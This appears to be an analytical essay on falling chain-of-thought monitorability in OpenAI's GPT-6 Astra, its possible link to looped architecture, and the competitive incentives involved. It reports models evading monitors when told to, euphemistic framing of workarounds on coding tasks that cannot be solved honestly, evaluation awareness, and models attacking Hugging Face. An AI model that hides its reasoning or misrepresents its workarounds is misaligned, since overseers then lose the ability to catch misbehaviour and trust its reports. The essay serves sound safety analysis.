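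The score depends on both how often the monitor catches what it is meant to detect and how often it correctly flags nothing. A monitor that flags everything would catch every case but score zero.

When OpenAI did not encourage the models to evade monitoring, monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol for most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and sometimes wrote none. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long chains of thought of similar length.

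This is a different problem from o3's. A monitor can't read reasoning that the model never wrote, however clear the rest of the text is. In Emmons and colleagues' terms, the main loss is in coverage rather than legibility.

Some of the gap remained even in long chains of thought. In one set of health questions, a change the researchers made to the prompt influenced Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the change. In a set of coding tasks that can't be solved honestly, Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often presented its own as a normal way to organise code. OpenAI calls Astra's framing mildly euphemistic and doesn't regard it as clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

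Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned the hint or other change that had influenced them. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse than with Sol, so the clearer actions didn't make up for what was missing from the reasoning. Astra sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when OpenAI told it to, mainly on tasks that need little written reasoning.

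The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra before release. It found that the model's reasoning is generally understandable, but that it reasons in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5 and more often uses phrases with no clear meaning. This suggests some language drift as well as shorter reasoning. People outside OpenAI may not be able to check this, since they normally see only summaries of the reasoning. In the institute's long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

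The institute's most striking result is how much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. The institute gave models competition mathematics problems to answer immediately, and estimated the problem length, measured by the time people need, at which each model fails half the time. This was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its score. But OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more without a chain of thought than earlier models.

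### Did recurrent depth cause the decline?

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote before the release that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had just led an investigation into a July incident in which several of OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* quotes him as saying that losing the models' chains of thought would have "greatly undermined our investigation". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, was just as alarmed.

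OpenAI's researchers agree that monitorability is declining but give a different cause. Pachocki called the chain of thought fragile and said it was getting worse "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI and lead author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, attributed the decline to models becoming more capable. Korbak was still "deeply worried" because OpenAI's safety strategy relies on this monitoring and has no good substitute.

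In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), Raschka also doubts that looping is to blame. Reusing layers doesn't stop a model from writing its reasoning. A model that can do more before each token may need fewer written steps, but a larger ordinary model would have the same effect. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese translation with an introduction, summarises the argument by saying that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs fewer written steps. GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol was harder to interpret.

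Capability and architecture could both explain the decline, though. If loops let a model compute more before each token, they make it more capable, which lets it write less. Korbak could be right that the decline comes from capability even if much of that capability comes from looping.

The system card doesn't rule this out. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain why Astra has become better at controlling its chain of thought, for example when told to write it in a certain way. That claim doesn't cover monitorability as a whole, or what the model can do without writing. OpenAI also found that this control increased during reinforcement learning, more than it had with earlier models, and that it was correlated with the ability to work without a chain of thought.

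Pachocki's factor of two also allows for this. If every current OpenAI model has between half and twice the depth of GPT-4, Astra could be up to four times as deep as Sol. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 doubles the length of the problems a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. The increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is a factor of 8.6, or about 3.1 doublings, which extra depth alone would explain if Astra were 1.3^3.1 ≈ 2.3 times as deep as Sol.

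This calculation shows only that a modest increase in depth could matter a lot. The 1.3 figure is a tentative estimate, and repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one. A wider model or better training would also raise the score. Redwood Research seems right to conclude that the cause is unclear but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it.

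OpenAI could test whether the loops reduce written reasoning by training two otherwise similar models, one with loops and one without, until they are about equally capable. If the looped model wrote less of its reasoning, the architecture would be at least partly responsible. If both models wrote about the same amount, Korbak's and Raschka's explanation would look much stronger.

### How many loops could a model use?

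Greenblatt's main worry after Pachocki's statement was that Astra might have a "dial" that OpenAI had set low but could easily turn up. He asked whether OpenAI could improve Astra's performance by running more loops, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether the design would make it natural to build much deeper models in future. An ordinary transformer has no such dial, because any added layers have to be trained. He also asked whether Astra was unusually good at reasoning within a single pass. The UK AI Security Institute's result suggests that it is, but OpenAI hasn't answered the other two questions.

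Research on smaller models gives some reason to doubt that many loops are useful. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes a summary of this research, but Anthropic's model Claude Fable wrote it, and the article's author had not checked most of it against the original papers. According to the summary, ordinary looped models in one study got worse at between three and six loops and broke down at nine, while a more stable version trained with up to 12. Larger models have used fewer loops. Huginn averaged 32, the later Ouro used four, and Loopie, the largest so far at 20 billion parameters, used two.

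The article's guess is that Astra uses three or four loops. If performance stops improving after a few loops, competition won't push developers towards hundreds. But researchers may not yet know how to train models well with more loops, and Loopie is probably far smaller than Astra.

It is also unclear how much depth would be dangerous. The safety researcher Fabien Roger has suggested that a model still reasons mainly in text if it never goes more than 100,000 operations without passing its reasoning through words. By this count, GPT-3 performs about 400 operations per pass, so it could run about 250 loops without exceeding the limit. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, thinks limits of this kind are far too generous. Specialists in circuit complexity, the branch of mathematics that studies what circuits of a given depth can compute, have told him that a limit on depth guarantees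 little unless it is very low.

The UK AI Security Institute's result supports Irving's caution. If Pachocki is right about Astra's depth, a model well below Roger's threshold can already solve half-hour problems without writing anything down.

### Why one company can make the change

OpenAI trains Astra, runs it and controls much of the software around it, so, like the owner of all 100 offices in the earlier example, it can switch without persuading anyone else. A looped model still takes in and produces ordinary tokens, so customers, tools and monitoring programs can work as before. The barrier is therefore OpenAI's own judgement about the benefits and drawbacks of switching and how others would react.

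Looping can make a smaller model perform like a larger one. In one published experiment, running a block of layers twice was about as good as having 1.38 times as many parameters. At that rate, a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would match an ordinary one with 10 trillion. Looping uses more computation per token, but a model that needs twice as much per token would use the same total if it wrote half as many tokens.

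Switching to a looped model also looks much easier than switching to Coconut, which made a small Qwen model much less accurate. A looped model learns from human text like any other language model. Its developers can add one loop at a time and stop when more loops no longer help, so the new design need not perform worse at first.

OpenAI reads chains of thought to catch misbehaviour and investigate incidents, so it is worse off if it loses some of its ability to monitor the model. If it did limit the number of loops to preserve legibility, it took this loss into account to some extent. But a company has less reason to consider how the loss affects others, such as outside investigators or the victims of an attack that a monitor might have caught.

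Competition can make the problem worse. Kahn reports that several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Suppose a developer that adds loops takes 10 in profit from a rival that doesn't, but loses 4 because its model is harder to oversee. The table shows the result for one developer.

| | Rival adds no loops | Rival adds loops |
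|---|---|---|
| Adds no loops | 0 | −10 |
| Adds loops | 6 | −4 |

Each developer does better by adding loops, whatever its rival does. But if both add them, neither takes business from the other, and both lose 4. Developers in this position would need an agreement to keep their standard, whereas the Southern railways needed one to leave theirs together. Pachocki seems to have had a similar danger in mind when he warned of "a race into unmonitorability", though he blamed confused reporting for starting it.

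So far, outside pressure has consisted mostly of norms and requests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-authored *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which asked developers to report how well their models can be monitored. OpenAI has done that for Astra. Researchers from other companies also contributed to the paper, but as individuals, so it doesn't commit their employers to anything. Redwood Research wants companies to publish their models' opaque serial depth too, which would let outsiders see whether a developer was increasing it.

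OpenAI has gone further, saying that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. Because it didn't define the limit, it could keep this promise at almost any level of monitorability, so the promise does little to reassure competitors or the public. A maximum depth, or a minimum score on a published test, would be easier to enforce.

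*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card that OpenAI published in November for GPT-6 Astra's successor. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring, and it showed more signs of evaluation awareness. OpenAI released the model despite these results. Mowshowitz sees no sign of a plan to reverse the decline in monitorability, but notes that monitors can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape if they have access to both the model's reasoning and its actions.
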